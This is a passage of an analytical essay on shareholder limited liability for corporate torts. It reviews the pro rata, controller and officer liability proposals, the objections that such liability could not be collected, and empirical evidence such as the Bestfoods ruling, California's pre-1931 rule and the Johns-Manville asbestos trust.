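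The company's managers could set the date by announcing that they expected claims larger than the company's value. They would have good reason to do so, because trading in the shares would probably collapse until buyers knew they were safe from the old claims. If managers failed to act or chose too late a date, a court could set one at the victims' request. In doubtful cases, the court should pick the earliest plausible date.

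After that date, new buyers could trade the shares without taking on any liability for the accident. Anna would remain liable but could buy insurance against the bill. Insurers already sold some cover for past losses whose final cost was unknown, as they did after a fire at the MGM hotel.

The arrangement creates a conflict between old and new shareholders. Every dollar that stays in the company reduces what Anna owes, but the new owners could vote to take the money out. They could also reject a reasonable settlement, knowing that she would pay if the trial went badly. Hansmann and Kraakman would require managers to prevent this, for example by insuring the company against the judgment soon after the date. If that was impossible, a separate committee might have to negotiate for the old shareholders.

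Under this rule, a shareholder still owes nothing if she sells before the managers realize that claims are likely, even if the company was secretly poisoning its workers while she held shares. She loses only the discount that buyers demand for the chance of hidden harm. Hansmann and Kraakman accept this weakness to get a rule that courts can administer.

### A question of tort law

Lawyers had usually treated shareholders' liability as part of company law because they thought stock markets could not function without limited liability. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that a pro rata rule removes this worry and leaves an ordinary question of tort law. In their view, judges should consider whether the shareholders or the people at risk could prevent the harm or insure against it more cheaply.

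A court would normally award full damages against a subsidiary, even if its parent had to pay most of them, but it might award less against a small firm whose owners had invested most of their savings in it. Hansmann and Kraakman think some losses should stay with the victims or their insurers, but they see no reason to assume this of every loss that exceeds a company's assets.

Hansmann and Kraakman consider the cap a crude protection against courts that award too much, because it helps a company that knowingly exposed workers to poison as well as one that faces a claim nobody could have foreseen. Defenders of the cap sometimes value it for this protection, but Hansmann and Kraakman would rather change the rules on liability and damages directly. They also suggest that courts might become more careful if they knew thousands of individuals would have to pay.

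Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal requires courts to separate tort claims from contract claims. Easterbrook and Fischel count employees and consumers as voluntary creditors, whose wages or prices already reflect the risk. But Hansmann and Kraakman exclude from this group people who could not have judged the danger beforehand, whom they see as needing protection. They think courts could make this distinction because courts already make a similar one when deciding whether a customer has validly given up a warranty.

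Hansmann and Kraakman would also change who gets paid first when a company fails. All contract creditors would be paid before the victims, not just secured lenders as now, unless the company and its creditors agreed otherwise. Lenders could then ignore the danger of accidents, and victims could collect the shortfall from shareholders. But if the shareholders could not pay, the victims would be worse off than they are now.

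Treating the issue as tort law also affects which state's rules apply. In *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*, Hansmann and Kraakman (1992) imagine Union Carbicide, a chemical company incorporated in Delaware that has placed an Illinois plant in a subsidiary worth $20 million. A gas leak kills 2,000 people and maims 8,000, causing $10 billion in damages. Illinois has adopted pro rata liability, while Delaware protects shareholders, including parent companies.

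If Delaware's law applies, the victims collect $20 million, or 0.2 percent of their damages. If Illinois law applies, they also receive the parent's $5 billion and can pursue its shareholders for the remaining $5 billion or so. An investor with a $100 million portfolio that includes $50,000 of the parent's stock would lose that $50,000 and owe nearly $50,000 more, for a total loss of about 0.1 percent of her portfolio.

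Hansmann and Kraakman argue that the law of the place where people are hurt should govern shareholders' liability. Otherwise, a state could attract companies, and the fees they pay, by protecting their shareholders at the expense of victims who live elsewhere. In their 1991 article they warned that Delaware would have a strong incentive to cap any company's liability for a tort at, say, $5,000. According to Verstein, however, courts in most American states treat limited liability as an internal affair of the company and apply the law of the state that chartered it.

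### What they left open

Hansmann and Kraakman conclude that the case for the cap now rests on the fear that courts would award too much, the difficulty of enforcing unlimited liability across borders, and the possibility that shareholders would find ways to avoid paying. It no longer rests on the needs of companies or stock markets. They think none of these three problems is serious enough to justify keeping the cap, but that together they make the choice difficult.

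Hansmann and Kraakman treat avoidance as probably the most serious cost of unlimited liability. A company might sell its dangerous business to what they call a "high roller", someone rich enough to buy it with borrowed money but not rich enough to pay for a disaster. Such an owner might run the business badly as well as carelessly. They doubt that many people have the money, skill and appetite for risk to do this. They also note that putting dangerous work in subsidiaries would no longer protect the parent, which would have to pay as a shareholder. Avoidance might therefore become less common but more wasteful where it occurred, and they could not say whether its total cost would rise or fall.

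Easterbrook and Fischel admitted that they did not know how much harm the cap caused, and Hansmann and Kraakman admitted that they did not know what removing it would cost. They disagreed partly about what to do until these crucial numbers were known. Easterbrook and Fischel gave weight to the fact that limited liability had survived, while Hansmann and Kraakman thought that a rule which lets owners impose losses on strangers needs a positive justification. Their demand is reasonable, but the lack of such a justification would not show that the pro rata rule is better.

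In a reply to the law professor Joseph Grundfest, *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability*, Hansmann and Kraakman (1992) wrote that they were not "unqualified advocates" of their own proposal. They said someone would first have to compare its costs with those of doing nothing, or of regulating dangerous products and processes directly. By then their critics had largely stopped arguing that stock markets need limited liability and were asking whether anyone could collect the money from shareholders. LoPucki has since raised the same objection in *Against Limited Liability*, arguing that the pro rata rule would require thousands of lawsuits, while making a company's controller pay would usually require one.

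## Whether unlimited liability could be collected, and who else might pay

Pro rata liability would make companies safer only if courts could collect the money from shareholders. In 1992 Grundfest and another law professor, Janet Cooper Alexander, argued that courts often could not. Later writers have looked for other parties who would be easier to sue.

### Grundfest's objection: the shares would change hands

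In *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability*, Grundfest accepted for the sake of argument that pro rata liability was good policy, but objected that it would have no effect.

In the plant example, an accident would leave $8 billion unpaid, and shareholders would owe $80 a share under the pro rata rule. If the chance of an accident is 2 percent each year, this liability costs an average of $1.60 a share per year for an investor whom courts can reach. An investor beyond their reach will pay more for the share because he avoids that cost.

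Shares in dangerous companies would therefore move to investors beyond the courts' reach, while people with houses and savings to lose would hold shares in safer companies. Both groups could then trade options and similar contracts to get back roughly the mix of risk and return they had before. Once unreachable investors owned most of the plant company, its share price would again not reflect the unpaid $8 billion, so its managers would again have no reason to spend 50 cents a share on extra care.

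In their reply, Hansmann and Kraakman agree that everything depends on whether there would be enough unreachable shareholders. They find four possible sources of such shareholders in Grundfest's article.

A company could issue very few shares and raise the rest of its money from substitutes, such as bonds that holders can convert into shares. Hansmann and Kraakman answer that this only concentrates the liability. If the plant company replaced 90 percent of its shares, each remaining share would carry $800 of the shortfall instead of $80, and victims would lose nothing as long as the remaining shareholders could pay. To escape the liability, the company would have to leave its shares with a few people who had little to lose and give real control to the bondholders. A court that saw this could treat the bonds as shares.

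A bank could also create a fund that owned only the plant company's shares, and sell investors bonds and options in the fund. Hansmann and Kraakman expect a court to ignore the fund and divide the bill among its investors according to what each had put in. They point out that courts easily defeated similar schemes before the 1930s, when shareholders in American banks could still owe more than they had invested.

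Small shareholders might escape liability because suing them would cost more than they owed. Hansmann and Kraakman propose that Congress send all the claims from a catastrophe to one court, stop shareholders from arguing the case again, and charge them the cost of collection.

Foreign shareholders are the hardest case, because their own courts may refuse to enforce an American judgment. Hansmann and Kraakman suggested that in dangerous industries at least 60 percent of shareholders should be American residents, institutions with substantial American assets, or investors from countries that accept the jurisdiction of American courts. A company could avoid this requirement by buying a very large amount of insurance. Grundfest pointed out that foreigners could set up an American investment company to hold the shares. Hansmann and Kraakman agreed and said the rule would have to count the investment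 company's owners.

They also compare their rule with the American corporate income tax, which lets companies deduct interest but not dividends. Companies could have avoided much of the tax by replacing shares with debt, yet they still pay large dividends and the government still collects substantial revenue.

Their reply is persuasive about the artificial schemes, which work only if courts tolerate them, but weaker on foreign owners. If victims could not collect from foreign owners holding 40 percent of the plant company's shares, they could lose $3.2 billion of the $8 billion, unless the law made the other shareholders pay that part too. Regulators would also have to list the dangerous industries in advance, and might leave out a new one.

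### Alexander's objection: no court could reach them all

In *Unlimited Shareholder Liability Through a Procedural Lens*, Alexander argued that if a single state, such as Illinois, adopted the pro rata rule, courts would still apply the law of the state that chartered the company. Even if Illinois law did apply, she thought, an Illinois court would have no constitutional authority over a shareholder in Massachusetts, because a court needs some connection between the defendant and the state where it sits. A partner has that connection through helping to control what the business does there, but a passive shareholder in a public company has no such control. Victims might have to bring separate cases in many states, perhaps long after the original trial.

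On choice of law, Hansmann and Kraakman rely on the example of California, which until 1931 held shareholders liable pro rata, including those of out-of-state companies that did business there. The Supreme Court upheld this in 1901, and again in 1914 even though the company's charter expressly protected its shareholders. Alexander replied that those shareholders could be taken to have accepted California's law for their business there. Hansmann and Kraakman admit that one state's power over another's companies is unsettled.

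On the court's authority, Hansmann and Kraakman imagine a Massachusetts widower who puts his life savings into an oil company worth $30 billion. The company spills oil in the Mississippi, an Illinois court awards $40 billion, and the widower loses everything. Alexander agrees that the court may do this. Hansmann and Kraakman think it arbitrary to bar the same court from charging the wealthy investor in their Union Carbicide example another $50,000. She would not have to travel to Illinois, because the company would defend the case for all shareholders. She could contest only whether she had owned shares at the relevant time.

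Both sides preferred a federal law, and Alexander described one she believed would be constitutional. Her objection is therefore strong against a state acting alone, but it does not rule out the pro rata rule itself.

Collection could be expensive even under a federal law. Mendelson (2002), in *A Control-Based Approach to Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, gives the example of victims with $5 million in injuries who must pursue 5,000 shareholders for $1,000 each. Making shareholders pay the collection costs helps only at the end of a long case, which the victims must fund up front and might lose.

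### Making the controller pay

Mendelson's solution is controller liability, which makes those who control a company, but not its passive investors, personally liable for its torts. Under her version, a shareholder with the "capacity to control" the company owes all of the unpaid damages, even if that shareholder owns only 60 percent of the shares. If several shareholders have that capacity, victims can collect the whole sum from any of them.

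She thinks the pro rata rule is too easy on controllers, who often get more from a company than their shares would bring, such as tax advantages or benefits for their other businesses. A 51 percent owner might also expect victims to give up on collecting from the many small shareholders who owe the other 49 percent.

A majority shareholder always counts as a controller under Mendelson's rule. Below 50 percent, courts would consider facts such as who else owns shares and who chooses the directors. She notes that the American Law Institute, a body that drafts model legal rules, presumes control above 25 percent. A pension fund whose 8 percent stake decides one board election would not count as a controller, and neither would a chief executive with a small stake.

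Mendelson's rule would have made Dow Chemical and Corning liable for the debts of Dow Corning, which made silicone breast implants. Each parent owned half of the company, and they filled its board with their own current and former officers and directors. When thousands of injury claims drove Dow Corning into bankruptcy in 1995, courts refused to pierce the veil and make the parents pay. Critics disputed the science behind the claims, but Mendelson argues that courts should deal with weak claims directly, whoever has to pay.

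Mendelson's test could leave large investors unsure whether they would be liable. In 1990 a federal appeals court held that a lender with the capacity to influence a borrower's waste disposal could owe cleanup costs. Banks protested, and Congress overturned the rule in 1996. Mendelson considers her test narrower than that rule, since it applies only to shareholders with significant stakes.

Mendelson would base liability on a shareholder's capacity to control a company, while LoPucki would base it on actual control. A 40 percent shareholder who never intervened might be fully liable under Mendelson's rule but owe nothing under LoPucki's. LoPucki's rule would also cover people who controlled a company without owning shares, and Mendelson's would not.

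The two proposals also differ on when a person must control the company to be liable. Suppose Dana controls the plant company when it stops inspecting its valves, then sells it to Eli, and the plant leaks a year later. Mendelson would hold Eli liable because he was in control when the accident happened. LoPucki would hold Dana liable because she was in control when the company did wrong, so she could not escape liability by selling before the leak.

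LoPucki would require foreign owners to accept the authority of American courts as a condition of doing business in the United States. He would exclude controllers from the American market if they used foreign law to avoid paying, and would apply diplomatic sanctions to countries that protected them. This plan answers much of Grundfest's objection, because passive foreign shareholders would owe nothing and most controllers would want to keep their access to the American market. The threat of exclusion is weaker against someone whose only American business has just gone bankrupt. LoPucki predicts that owners will run new and dangerous technologies, including AI, through companies designed to be unable to pay for the damage.

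Controller liability has a large gap, because a company with no controller has nobody to pay the shortfall. Mendelson acknowledges this gap but expects cautious managers to limit the danger in such companies. She cites an estimate that about half of publicly traded companies have a controlling owner. She doubts that many owners would give up control to avoid liability, since buyers often pay 30 or 40 percent extra for control.

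A 60 percent owner who bears the entire shortfall may also reject a worthwhile project if its risks cannot be insured. Glynn (2004), in *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability*, adds that investors would keep control while disguising their role, or reduce their stakes until they fell outside the rule. If large institutions did this, public companies would lose a useful check on their managers.

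### Making top officers or the chartering state pay

Glynn would make a company's highest-ranking officers liable for its torts instead. Employers are already liable for torts that employees commit at work, and he argues that courts could extend this principle to the people who direct the company without a new statute. Every company has at least one person in charge, so the rule would apply to widely held companies as well as those with a controlling founder. A company might appoint a figurehead with no savings, but Glynn would also hold liable anyone who acted as a top officer without the title. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Corporate executives should have more personal liability for a company’s actions* also favors liability for people who control a company through ownership or management.

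No chief executive could pay $8 billion, so Glynn's rule would work mainly by giving officers a reason to reduce risks and buy insurance. Hansmann and Kraakman reject liability for managers because they think it would make managers too cautious. Glynn replies that today's top executives are more willing to take risks than their predecessors were, because they are so mobile and well paid and so much of their pay is tied to results.

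Verstein wants the state that chartered a company to pay its unpaid tort claims. If the plant company was chartered in Delaware, the state could owe the victims $8 billion, about four times what it earns each year from incorporations. Delaware could then recover money from shareholders, officers or lenders if its law allowed it. It could also charge dangerous companies higher fees or require them to carry insurance. Verstein wants to make states weigh the harm that limited liability does to people elsewhere. He finds a precedent in space law, under which a country that launches an object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground.

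The state would owe no more than victims could have collected from the shareholders without the cap. It could also intervene in lawsuits, because a company that expected the state to pay might agree to an inflated settlement. The proposal would cover both founder-controlled and widely held companies, but a company might avoid it by incorporating abroad. A state that adopted the rule voluntarily would take on costs that competing states avoided, so Congress would probably have to impose it on every state.

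### Bankruptcy priority, compulsory insurance and veil piercing

A more modest reform would pay accident victims before lenders when a company fails. If the plant company had borrowed $1.2 billion, victims would receive all $2 billion of its assets, at the lenders' expense. Verstein also mentions a milder proposal to reserve about 20 percent of a bankrupt company's assets for unsecured creditors.

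Priority for tort claims would apply whoever owned the company, but it cannot produce more money than the company has. Hansmann and Kraakman's rule avoids that limit by reaching wealth outside the company. A company could also weaken priority by renting equipment it would otherwise have borrowed to buy.

Compulsory insurance can bring in outside money, up to the policy limit, and it too works for any pattern of ownership. Verstein warns that companies would look for the cheapest insurers, which may be the least able to pay, and that a state trying to attract companies might not supervise those insurers strictly. He also doubts that private insurers can credibly promise extremely large payments.

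Hansmann and Kraakman were skeptical of general insurance requirements too. The government would have to decide in advance how much cover each business needed, and Mendelson thinks it usually knows less about the risks than the companies do. Under the pro rata rule, shareholders would have their own reasons to learn about those risks. In their reply to Grundfest, Hansmann and Kraakman offer compulsory insurance only as an alternative for companies with many unreachable owners. They would set the required amount so high that nearly all companies would prefer to change their ownership.

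Courts could also pierce the veil more often. Millon would remove limited liability from shareholders who failed to insure against injuries to outsiders. This would mainly affect parent companies and owner-managers, who could protect themselves by buying insurance that courts considered adequate. Glynn thinks piercing is too unpredictable to support broad reform, partly because judges hesitate to remove a protection that legislatures gave to every shareholder. Piercing also does little when a company follows the rules. In Hansmann and Kraakman's Union Carbicide example, it would not help the victims because the parent always observed the legal formalities.

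### Who could pay the $8 billion

The amount that victims could collect depends on who owns the company. Suppose the plant company has no debt and a founder owns 60 percent of it. Her shares are worth $1.2 billion before the accident and nothing afterward, and she has another $300 million in other assets. The other shareholders can pay whatever they owe. If the company were widely held instead, no shareholder would have control and all of them could pay what they owed.

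| Rule | Collected from a founder-controlled company's backers | Collected from a widely held company's backers |
|---|---|---|
| Pro rata liability | $3.5 billion | Up to $8 billion, from thousands of people |
| Controller liability | $300 million | Nothing |
| Top-officer liability | $300 million if the founder runs the company | The officers' personal wealth |
| Chartering state pays | What shareholders could have paid, up to $8 billion | Up to $8 billion |
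| Victims paid before lenders | Nothing extra | Nothing extra |
| Compulsory insurance | Up to the required cover | Up to the required cover |
| Freer veil piercing | $300 million if the court holds only the founder liable | Probably nothing |

Controller liability works much better when the controller is a rich parent company. A parent with $18 billion in assets outside the plant could pay the whole shortfall, so it would take the extra care.

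The founder would still refuse to pay for the extra care. Her 60 percent share of the $50 million annual cost is $30 million, while cutting the chance of an accident by one percentage point reduces her expected loss by $15 million, compared with $12 million under the present cap. She would need $1.8 billion in assets outside the company for controller liability to make the extra care financially worthwhile for her.

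## What the evidence shows about limited liability and harm

The plant company and its founder are imaginary, and evidence about real firms is scarce. Almost every company has the same liability cap, so economists can rarely compare firms that have it with firms that don't. They rely on the few occasions when the law changed and the few places that kept an unusual rule.

### Small firms in hazardous industries

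Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied hazards that take years to cause disease, such as toxic dust in a workplace. The delay gives a company time to move its assets out of claimants' reach, and the damages are large enough to make the effort worthwhile. One method is to buy the dangerous work from a small, separate firm. If many companies did this, small firms should have multiplied in dangerous industries as the threat of lawsuits grew. Ringleb and Wiggins tested this prediction by statistically analyzing small firms that entered the American economy between 1967 and 1980.

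Hansmann and Kraakman cite evidence that small firms formed noticeably faster in relatively hazardous industries than general industrial trends would explain. Later writers often put the effect at roughly a 20 percent increase in the number of small corporations.

Ringleb and Wiggins concluded that tort liability may be a poor way to control hazardous industry, because firms can escape it. Hansmann and Kraakman replied that one could just as easily conclude that limited liability should be reexamined. The data cannot settle this disagreement, because if lawsuits push dangerous work into firms that can't pay, a lawmaker could either rely less on lawsuits or make it harder to avoid paying.

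The finding has weaknesses. Nobody can tell from a count of new firms why people founded them, so Hansmann and Kraakman go too far when they say that a very large proportion were founded mainly to avoid liability. The federal government set up agencies for workplace safety and the environment around 1970, and companies may have used small firms to avoid inspectors as well as lawsuits. Ringleb and Wiggins also did not report how many of the firms were subsidiaries, which matters because unlimited liability would make much more difference for a subsidiary with a rich parent than for an independent firm whose owner has little to lose.

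*Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares pollution releases across American states that adopted strict liability at different times. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from liability, but their number did not necessarily grow. Overall, strict liability made accidental releases rarer and less severe, so the threat of damages still had some effect. That result appears only when the analysis allows for the possibility that pollution influenced which states adopted strict liability.

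### A ruling that protected parent companies

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021). It examines a change in who pays to clean up toxic sites under Superfund, a 1980 American law that lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) charge the polluters. Cleaning up a high-priority site costs $43 million on average, and some sites cost far more.

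If a subsidiary went bankrupt before paying, the agency would try to make its parent company pay. Federal appeals courts disagreed about when the parent was liable. In some regions, a parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or even if it only had the power to. In others, it was liable only if a court pierced the corporate veil.

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the broader tests. Unless a court pierced the veil, a parent would now be liable only if it had run the polluting facility itself. Taking an active part in the subsidiary's general affairs was not enough (FindLaw, *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA*).

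The ruling gave parent companies much stronger protection in the regions that had used the broad tests and changed little elsewhere, so Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups of regions from 1994 to 2003. Their data cover 6,953 parents with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals, so that a parent's financial troubles or a chemical's falling popularity would not distort the result.

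In the five years after the ruling, plants in the affected regions increased their toxic pollution of the ground by 5 to 9 percent relative to the other plants. The increase was about 17 percent for plants whose parent company was publicly traded. Pollution from chemicals known to harm people increased about as much as pollution from other chemicals. Plants with no parent company, which had nothing to gain from the ruling, showed no increase.

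Production and employment barely changed, so the increase in pollution came from weaker prevention rather than higher output. Changes to equipment and production processes that reduce pollution became 15 to 17 percent less common, although plants kept up simpler measures such as better record keeping. The effect came mainly from subsidiaries closer to insolvency, where a parent's liability protection is most likely to matter. Shavell's model predicts this pattern when a firm's owner has less to lose.

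The main weakness is the way Akey and Appel measured pollution. Nearly 85 percent of their observations show no ground pollution. They used the logarithm of pollution, which makes equal percentage changes count equally. Zero has no logarithm, so they first added one pound to every figure. As a result, an increase from zero to one pound counts as much as an increase from 1,000 to 2,001 pounds.

Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, showed that this common technique can get even the direction of an effect wrong. They reanalyzed the data behind six finance papers, including Akey and Appel's, with a method that can handle zeros. All six estimates changed markedly, and three changed direction. The figure of 5 to 9 percent is therefore a poor guide to how many more pounds of pollution the ruling caused.

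The evidence on prevention doesn't have this problem, because Akey and Appel recorded only whether a plant had taken a particular kind of measure. Plants had changed their processes in about 5 percent of observations, so a 15 to 17 percent drop is a fall of less than one percentage point. The effect is small, but it is better evidence of weaker care than the pollution totals. Akey and Appel also found that subsidiaries in the affected regions became about one percentage point more likely to have a high-risk credit score, compared with an average of 4.3 percent.

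The comparison rests on only eleven court regions, so other events in a few of them could have affected the result. Akey and Appel dropped each region in turn and still found an increase in pollution. Their evidence concerns parent companies, and even Easterbrook and Fischel thought the case for capping a parent company's liability was weak. It doesn't show how a company would behave if thousands of individual shareholders lost their protection.

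### When shareholders owed more than they invested

California is the best test of whether a stock market can work with pro rata unlimited liability. It kept that rule until a reform carried out between 1929 and 1931, when large public companies were already common. That makes it almost unique, according to the working paper *Limited Liability in California*.

If investors had disliked the old rule, share prices should have risen when it ended, but Weinstein (2003) found no sign that they did. In *Limited Liability in California 1928–31: It's the Lawyers* (2005), Weinstein asked who had wanted the reform if shareholders gained nothing detectable from it, and his answer was lawyers.

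A small effect would be hard to detect because lawmakers changed the rule in stages, so investors did not learn the news on a single day, and because the 1929 crash fell in the middle of the changes. Weinstein's result is good evidence that unlimited liability was not seriously harming California's companies, but weaker evidence that it did them no harm at all.

American Express kept unlimited liability even longer. It was a joint stock company from 1850 until 1965 and had as many as 25,000 shareholders, who were liable pro rata. Carney describes a study by Peter Grossman which found that the shares traded easily and showed no unusual price behavior. These findings contradict the prediction that scattered investors would refuse to hold such shares or would need to investigate one another's wealth.

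But American Express mostly sold travelers' checks and credit cards, so it was unlikely to injure thousands of people. In 1963 creditors did sue it for more than twice its net assets, because it had certified stocks of soybean oil. Carney doubts that investors had foreseen this danger. The case therefore shows that investors will accept unlimited liability when they think they will probably never have to pay. Shareholders of a chemical company might be less willing to accept it.

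Banks provide more evidence about risk. From 1865 until the 1930s, shareholders in many American banks had double liability. If the bank failed, they could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares. The economists Benjamin Esty and Richard Grossman separately compared banks under stricter and looser rules. Esty found that banks whose shareholders could owe more held fewer risky assets. Grossman found that double liability reduced risk-taking in calm periods but not during widespread financial distress.

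Carney reports that receivers collected 50.8 percent of what they demanded from bank shareholders. The legal scholars Macey and Miller considered this a success, because many of the shareholders were probably insolvent. But the figure also supports Grundfest and Alexander's doubts about collection, because receivers failed to collect about half the money even though the shareholders' maximum liability was known and courts had experience making them pay.

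Scottish banks in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries offer some evidence that unlimited liability held back investment. Some had limited liability and others did not. Carney describes research by Carr and Mathewson showing that the limited banks were on average ten times as large as the unlimited ones, and that all the unlimited banks switched when the law allowed it. Shareholders in the unlimited banks also earned higher returns, which suggests that they wanted compensation for the added risk. But Evans and Quigley found that the unlimited banks together held most of Scotland's banking assets. Depositors liked these banks, and received a list of the bank's shareholders instead of information about its assets.

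The Scottish evidence concerns joint and several liability. California and American Express used the pro rata rule that Hansmann and Kraakman favor, and researchers found no damage to share trading in either case. This gives their position some support, although none of these shareholders faced the mass injury claims that became common later in the twentieth century.

### Johns-Manville and its victims

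Johns-Manville was once the largest American producer of asbestos, whose fibers can cause fatal disease decades after a worker breathes them in. By 1982 it faced more than 16,000 lawsuits and expected many more, so it filed for bankruptcy although its business was still sound. The bankruptcy plan created a victims' trust, which opened in 1988 and was funded with cash, insurance money, a large block of the company's shares and a right to part of its future profits.

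The trust paid the first claimants in full and soon ran short of cash. In 1990 a federal judge halted most payments, and they were still on hold when Hansmann and Kraakman published their proposal in 1991. Under a new plan in 1995, the trust began paying 10 percent of each claim's assessed value. In 2001 it cut this to 5 percent because several times as many people had filed claims as its planners had expected. The percentage has changed since then but has stayed below 10.

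Under a schedule adopted in 2002, the trust valued a standard claim for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, at $350,000. It paid 5 percent of that, so the victim received $17,500. Shareholders who had collected dividends while the company exposed its workers to asbestos did not have to contribute any of the other $332,500.

Victims could often collect from other asbestos companies too, so the 5 percent figure doesn't measure how much of their total losses they recovered. Unlimited liability might not have covered the rest, because many people who profited from asbestos in earlier decades would have sold their shares before Hansmann and Kraakman's rule made anyone liable.

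### Whether unpaid victims are rare

Schley (2020), in *Is Owning Stock an Abnormally Dangerous Activity?*, calls limited liability a "phantom problem" and asks where the uncompensated victims are. Schley argues that insurers, lenders and managers have their own reasons to keep a company able to pay its debts, which also protects people it might injure. Penniless individuals also leave victims unpaid, and courts do not respond by holding someone richer liable. In Schley's view, share prices in California confirm that limited liability doesn't let owners shift costs to other people, because the shares did not rise in value when owners gained its protection.

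Carney also cites the legal scholar Alan Schwartz, who argues that many mass injuries come from dangers nobody foresaw, and that no liability rule can make a company guard against a danger it doesn't know about. If so, some unpaid claims are evidence of bad luck rather than too little care.

Large unpaid claims are easy to find, however. Akey and Appel list three companies that filed for bankruptcy while facing Superfund claims: Lyondell ($4.8 billion), Asarco ($3.6 billion) and Chemtura ($2.1 billion). In each case, the EPA recovered only a fraction of its initial claim. An initial claim may exceed the actual cleanup cost, but these sums are substantial and come from just one statute in one country.

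Counting bankruptcies also misses some cases in which victims aren't fully compensated. Simkovic points out that victims, regulators and courts may accept less money, or drop a case, when a full award would push a company into insolvency. Hansmann and Kraakman give the example of victims who accept $45 million for a claim worth $100 million. The count also leaves out companies that sell their assets and dissolve before victims sue.

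This reply is plausible but hard to test, because nobody records the claims that victims never bring. Critics of the cap have not measured how much victims give up in settlements, and Schley is right that they have not shown how common the problem is.

The argument about lenders works only for moderate losses. Simkovic considers a company with $50 million from shareholders and $50 million from lenders. The lenders want to prevent an accident that would cost $80 million, because they would lose $30 million. They have no reason to care whether an accident costs $100 million or $10 billion, since they lose $50 million in both cases.

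California's share prices are also weaker evidence than Schley believes. Large tort claims were uncommon in 1931, and LoPucki notes that states adopted limited liability before tort liability expanded in the 1960s and 1970s. A protection that owners rarely needed would have added little to share prices. Simkovic suggests that lenders may also have received part of the benefit.

Akey and Appel applied a similar test to more recent companies and got a different answer. Around the Supreme Court's hearing in *Bestfoods*, the shares of parent companies with more of their plants in the affected regions gained roughly 1 percent relative to other parents' shares. Share prices did not move in response to the decision, perhaps because the hearing had already made the outcome clear. By Schley's reasoning, investors in 1998 thought that the stronger cap would let these companies leave some costs to others.

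### The claim that the cap costs 20 percent of GDP

LoPucki gives a much larger estimate. He writes that the loss from limited liability may equal 20 percent of gross domestic product, which would make it "perhaps the largest single drag on the American economy". He credits Simkovic with a conservative estimate of $4.3 trillion for 2017.

Simkovic derived this figure from *Tyranny of the Bottom Line*, a 1996 book by the accountant Ralph Estes, and not from data on limited liability. Estes had added up the harm that American business did to workers, customers, communities and the nation, and his total for 1994 was $2.618 trillion. Simkovic adjusted that total for inflation to get $4.3 trillion, then divided it by 2017 GDP to get 22 percent. Estes's unadjusted total was 36 percent of 1994 GDP, which was about $7.3 trillion.

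Price-fixing, monopoly and deceptive advertising account for $1.2 trillion of Estes's total, or almost half. Simkovic acknowledges that counting monopoly prices may stretch the idea of an externalized cost. Without these three costs, the total falls to about 12 percent of GDP in 2017.

Even the smaller figure does not measure what the cap costs. Estes counted harm by all businesses, including those whose owners have no limited liability and companies that could easily pay for the harm. If a rich company lawfully pollutes the air, its neighbors are harmed, but they would have no claim against its shareholders under any of the proposals to lift the cap. Deaths from cancer caused by work account for another $275 billion, although American workers usually must use workers' compensation for such illnesses instead of suing their employers.

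No one appears to have estimated the cost of limited liability. An estimate would have to count the harm for which victims had valid claims that the company could not pay but its owners could have. It would also have to include the accidents that happened because owners expected not to pay.

Simkovic also gives a lower estimate of 4 to 5 percent of GDP, based on figures that the writer David Korten published in 1999. It has the same basic flaw, since it counts harm from cigarettes, unsafe vehicles and dangerous workplaces whether or not the companies could pay. It also isn't independent of Estes's work, because nearly half of it is the same $274.7 billion estimate for work-related cancer deaths that Estes used.

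Simkovic argues that even if Estes's total is five times too high, the harm is large enough to cancel annual economic growth of around 2.5 percent. But a cost equal to 4 percent of GDP every year makes people poorer without changing how fast the economy grows. His more modest claim that businesses impose large costs on outsiders is reasonable, though LoPucki's 20 percent is not a usable estimate of what share of those costs comes from limited liability.

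### Why rare catastrophes are missing from the data

These studies cover events that are frequent enough to count, such as pollution releases, bank failures and the founding of small firms. A catastrophe that might happen once in a century provides almost no cases to compare.

Akey and Appel's data cover roughly 19,500 plants, about half of them in the affected regions. Over the five years after the ruling, the plants in those regions operated for a combined total of at most about 49,000 years. If each plant had a one-in-10,000 risk of a disaster per year, the expected number of disasters would be about five. If the ruling doubled that risk, the expected number would be about ten, and chance could easily hide the difference. If the ruling instead raised the risk from one in a million to two in a million, there would probably be no disasters at all, and the data would look the same whether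 or not the ruling had made the plants less safe.

Evidence from smaller accidents may not carry over to much larger ones. In Shavell's model, the cap weakens care most when the possible harm is many times larger than the firm's assets, so an effect that is small for a $43 million cleanup could be much larger for a $10 billion accident. But public attention, government inspectors and managers' fear of disaster might restrain a firm more when the stakes are that high. On the other hand, Richard Grossman found that double liability seemed to stop restraining banks in the crises when restraint mattered most.

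Johns-Manville is the closest case in scale, but asbestos harmed people slowly. The company kept operating, and its profits helped pay victims for years after the bankruptcy. A sudden disaster that killed people nearby and destroyed the company's business would leave no such income for victims.

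## Whether limited tort liability is a privilege

The unpaid claims against Johns-Manville are evidence that the cap shifts losses onto people who did not consent to them, which is premise 3 of the argument about AI companies. Premise 2, that the cap is a benefit the law confers on owners, needs separate support. Some defenders of the corporation reject premise 2 because they think a passive shareholder would owe an injured stranger nothing even if no legislature had ever limited liability.

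### Four descriptions of the cap

Critics call the cap an immunity, a privilege, a subsidy or free insurance, and these words make different claims.

"Immunity" is the most modest description of limited liability. In the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's terms, a person has an immunity when someone else lacks the legal power to change her rights or duties. The town that wins its case against the haulage company can't legally make an investor with $500 million in the bank pay the rest of the damages, so she has an immunity. But the town can't make people with no connection to the company pay either. Everyone is immune from most other people's debts, so the investor's immunity alone doesn't show that the law has favored her.

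In *Are Corporations Creatures of the State?*, a chapter of a 1979 book, the historian Robert Hessen defines a privilege as a favor or immunity that the law gives one party at another's expense. He argues that to prove companies have special privileges, a critic must find a feature that partnerships lack and that owners could not obtain by contract.

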